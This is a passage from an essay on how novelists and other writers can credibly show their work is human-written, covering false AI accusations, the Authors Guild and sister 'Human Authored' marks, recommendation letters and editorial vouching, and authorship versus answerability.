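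Honest authors can lose their reputations too. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette dropped Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after an investigation. Ballard blamed an editor she had hired and said her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do", Futurism's *Plot Twist* reported. In July, Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his first crime novel, which had attracted a two-book deal worth over $2 million. They could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). Falade denies using AI and cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) notes that nobody involved announced a finding that a machine wrote the book, though the agency indicated that parts of his account had changed.

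Kathryn O'Connor Mertens had told her agent categorically that she hadn't used AI, and her agency contract prohibited it. She also produced eleven drafts and a notebook. Her agent withdrew the novel anyway in November 2026, after others raised concerns about it, according to the letter that Kathleen Schmidt reprinted on Substack. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI, The Bookseller reported in *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

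Neither Falade's case nor hers has been publicly resolved. But if the book trade punishes unproven suspicion, an honest author has to consider the risk of a false accusation before she signs. With the same invented sums, a declaration that earns her $1,000 but exposes her to a $20,000 loss is no longer worth making once her chance of being falsely accused passes 5%.

### "Human Authored" on the cover

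Several authors' organisations now offer marks that require the author to sign the declaration and set a penalty if it is false. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to any author with a book published in the United States. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by then. A non-member proves her identity to an outside company, signs a licence agreement for each title and pays $10. The book then gets a number in a public register, but the Guild does not check the manuscript for AI.

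Sister schemes followed in Britain and Canada:

| Scheme | Who can use the mark | What backs it | AI use it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild, US | Authors of books published in the US | Identity check and licence agreement | Spelling and grammar tools, a trifling amount of text, outlining only "at a very high level" |
| Society of Authors, UK | Authors who sign the declaration | Signed declaration | Assistance such as spelling, brainstorming and research |
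| Writers' Union of Canada | Members, for sole-authored books since 2020 | Legal declaration | Anything that doesn't generate text, including outlining |

The British details come from the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, and the Canadian ones from The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The three schemes all use the label "Human Authored" but differ on whether AI may help with ideas. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* now treats using AI to develop characters and plot as outside the spirit of the mark, even if none of the AI's text survives. An earlier version allowed outlining with AI as long as it was preparatory, and the Canadian scheme still does. A reader of a certified Canadian novel therefore has the author's word that a human wrote the sentences, but not that a human devised the plot. The Canadian union also won't advise authors on whether a particular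 work qualifies, so two honest members could judge the same use of AI differently.

An honest author pays at most $10 and completes some paperwork to use one of these marks. A cheat does the same but also faces an expected penalty, so whether the marks meet the credibility condition depends on that penalty. Under the Guild's rules, a false claim breaches the licence and infringes its trademark, and may also count as consumer fraud, with significant damages.

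The American scheme looks strong against mass production, mainly because it limits each author to ten titles a year without special permission. At that rate, certifying all 370 of Hart's novels would cost one person only $3,700 but take 37 years. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, thinks scammers won't put in the effort, and she is probably right about spammers.

A newcomer with a single AI novel has much less to fear. The Guild's claim that the risks "most certainly" outweigh any benefit holds only if a false declaration has a good chance of being exposed, and the Guild knows of no truly reliable test. It defends self-certification by comparing it to the warranties in publishing contracts, which publishers don't verify either. Publishers Weekly (2026) notes, for example, that Penguin Random House's contracts require "original" work.

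The comparison with plagiarism is fair about the law but makes enforcement look easier than it is. A journalist can print a plagiarised passage next to its original, but generated prose has no original. Orélien, for example, eventually admitted plagiarising some of his early work after the newspaper *La Presse* set articles under his name from 2012 to 2014 beside the earlier texts they matched. He has never admitted that AI wrote any of the novel.

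Books By People, a British company, checks how a book was written before certifying it for a member publisher. Its short review covers how the author created the book, the manuscript's history and what the company calls "signature analysis". Its co-founder told Publishers Weekly (2025) that it decided against detection software because such software makes mistakes and is too easy to deceive. The review forces a cheat to invent a plausible history, which takes effort, but cheats know about it in advance and can prepare. The publisher's involvement may add more credibility than the review, because if one of a publisher's certified novels turned out to be written by AI, that would cast doubt on all its others.

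Other certifiers check less. The organiser of one scheme says in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* that she looks for a genuine social media presence and book listings but "cannot control if people lie". Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Under such a contract, the author makes the declaration to the publisher, the one reader who can ask for drafts and withhold payment. The author still has a motive to lie, and the clause in O'Connor Mertens's contract didn't remove her agent's doubts.

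### Borrowing someone else's name

A newcomer has little reputation to lose, but someone else can risk their own by vouching for her. In Knowledge at Wharton, Judd Kessler argues that a recommendation letter's value has always come from the recommender's willingness to send it, not from the effort of writing it. A firm that hires a poor candidate on a recommender's word will ignore that recommender's next letter. Many recommenders use a template or ask the candidate for a first draft. Kessler concludes that a letter keeps its value even if AI helps to write it.

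His evidence is a field experiment with Sara Heller of the University of Michigan on young people from New York City's summer jobs programme. The researchers chose at random who could receive a recommendation letter, asked supervisors to complete a short survey on the workers they thought deserved one, and turned the positive answers into letters. Four years later they estimated that a letter had raised a worker's earnings by 4.9%. The supervisors hadn't written the letters, so the benefit seems to have come from their judgement and not their prose. However, employers presumably didn't know the supervisors hadn't written them. Also, only 41% of recipients in one follow-up had used the letter in a job application.

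AI can still weaken this signal by making letters quick to write. Suppose a professor has 30 students, of whom six would suit a job. If she recommends five and four of them suit it, a student with her letter has an 80% chance of being a good match. If letters now take her a minute and refusing is awkward, she may recommend all 30, and the chance falls to 20%, the same as picking a student at random. The hour she used to spend on each letter helped her to say no. A firm that hires her students every year will notice the change, but a university that sees one letter from her in a decade won't. Readers also used to compare letters by their detail and warmth, but a chatbot can supply both for a student the professor barely remembers.

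Another weakness of vouching is that the person who vouches may not know how the text was written. Boréal received Orélien's manuscript in September 2025 and couldn't verify how he had worked before then. In mid-October 2026 it said it had no evidence beyond his word, and that a publisher's role was "not to demand proof from authors, but to stand by them". A week later it cut ties with him. An editor in that position adds nothing to the author's statement except her willingness to risk embarrassment. An editor who has argued over a writer's drafts for ten years has much better grounds for vouching, because she has seen how the sentences change and what the writer does when a chapter fails.

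A long public record helps in a similar way, because it gives a writer more to lose and lets readers compare her new work with her old. It can also count against her, as Orélien's old articles and blog did.

### Answering for a text and composing it

All these devices are meant to make a claim about who composed a text believable. An alternative is to ask who will take responsibility for the text. *What Makes Creation Human?* defines authorship that way, and the *Wall Street Journal* relied on much the same idea when it defended Druckenmiller's op-ed.

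Answerability is much easier to check than authorship. A reader can find out whether an adviser exists, has a licence and could be sued, but the adviser's text may not reliably show who wrote it. For tax advice or a news report, a named person who will be held responsible for mistakes protects the reader better than proof that the person chose every word, since the words might be badly chosen.

Readers don't neatly separate whether a person wrote a text from whether he stands behind it. In the study by Sahebi and colleagues, AI wrote one version of the text without the sender's oversight, so readers had good reason to doubt that he stood behind it. But they also gave lower ratings to a version in which he had used AI only to refine and present his own thoughts. Earlier research cited in the study found that the more help a writer had, from AI or a person, the less responsible people held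 her for the text.

Readers may be right to do so, because a writer who didn't compose a text has an excuse when it goes wrong. Ballard's defence was that somebody else had used the AI. Answerability works only if the signer gives up that excuse in advance, as an editor does when she takes responsibility for an article she didn't write.

It also doesn't cover writing that readers use to learn about the writer. John Degen of the Writers' Union of Canada has put the British mark on his own crime novel. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* on The Book (and Bird) Room (2026), he calls the declaration a promise to readers and says it is not about proof. The promise matters only to readers who care where the words came from, as many novel readers do.

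Ruth is plainly answerable for the condolence letter she sent Tomas, but he can learn almost nothing from that about whether she wrote it herself. He could ask her. She would have little to gain by lying and a friendship to lose, but he would probably never find out, so the threat of exposure would do little to deter her. If he believes her, it will be because he has known her for years.
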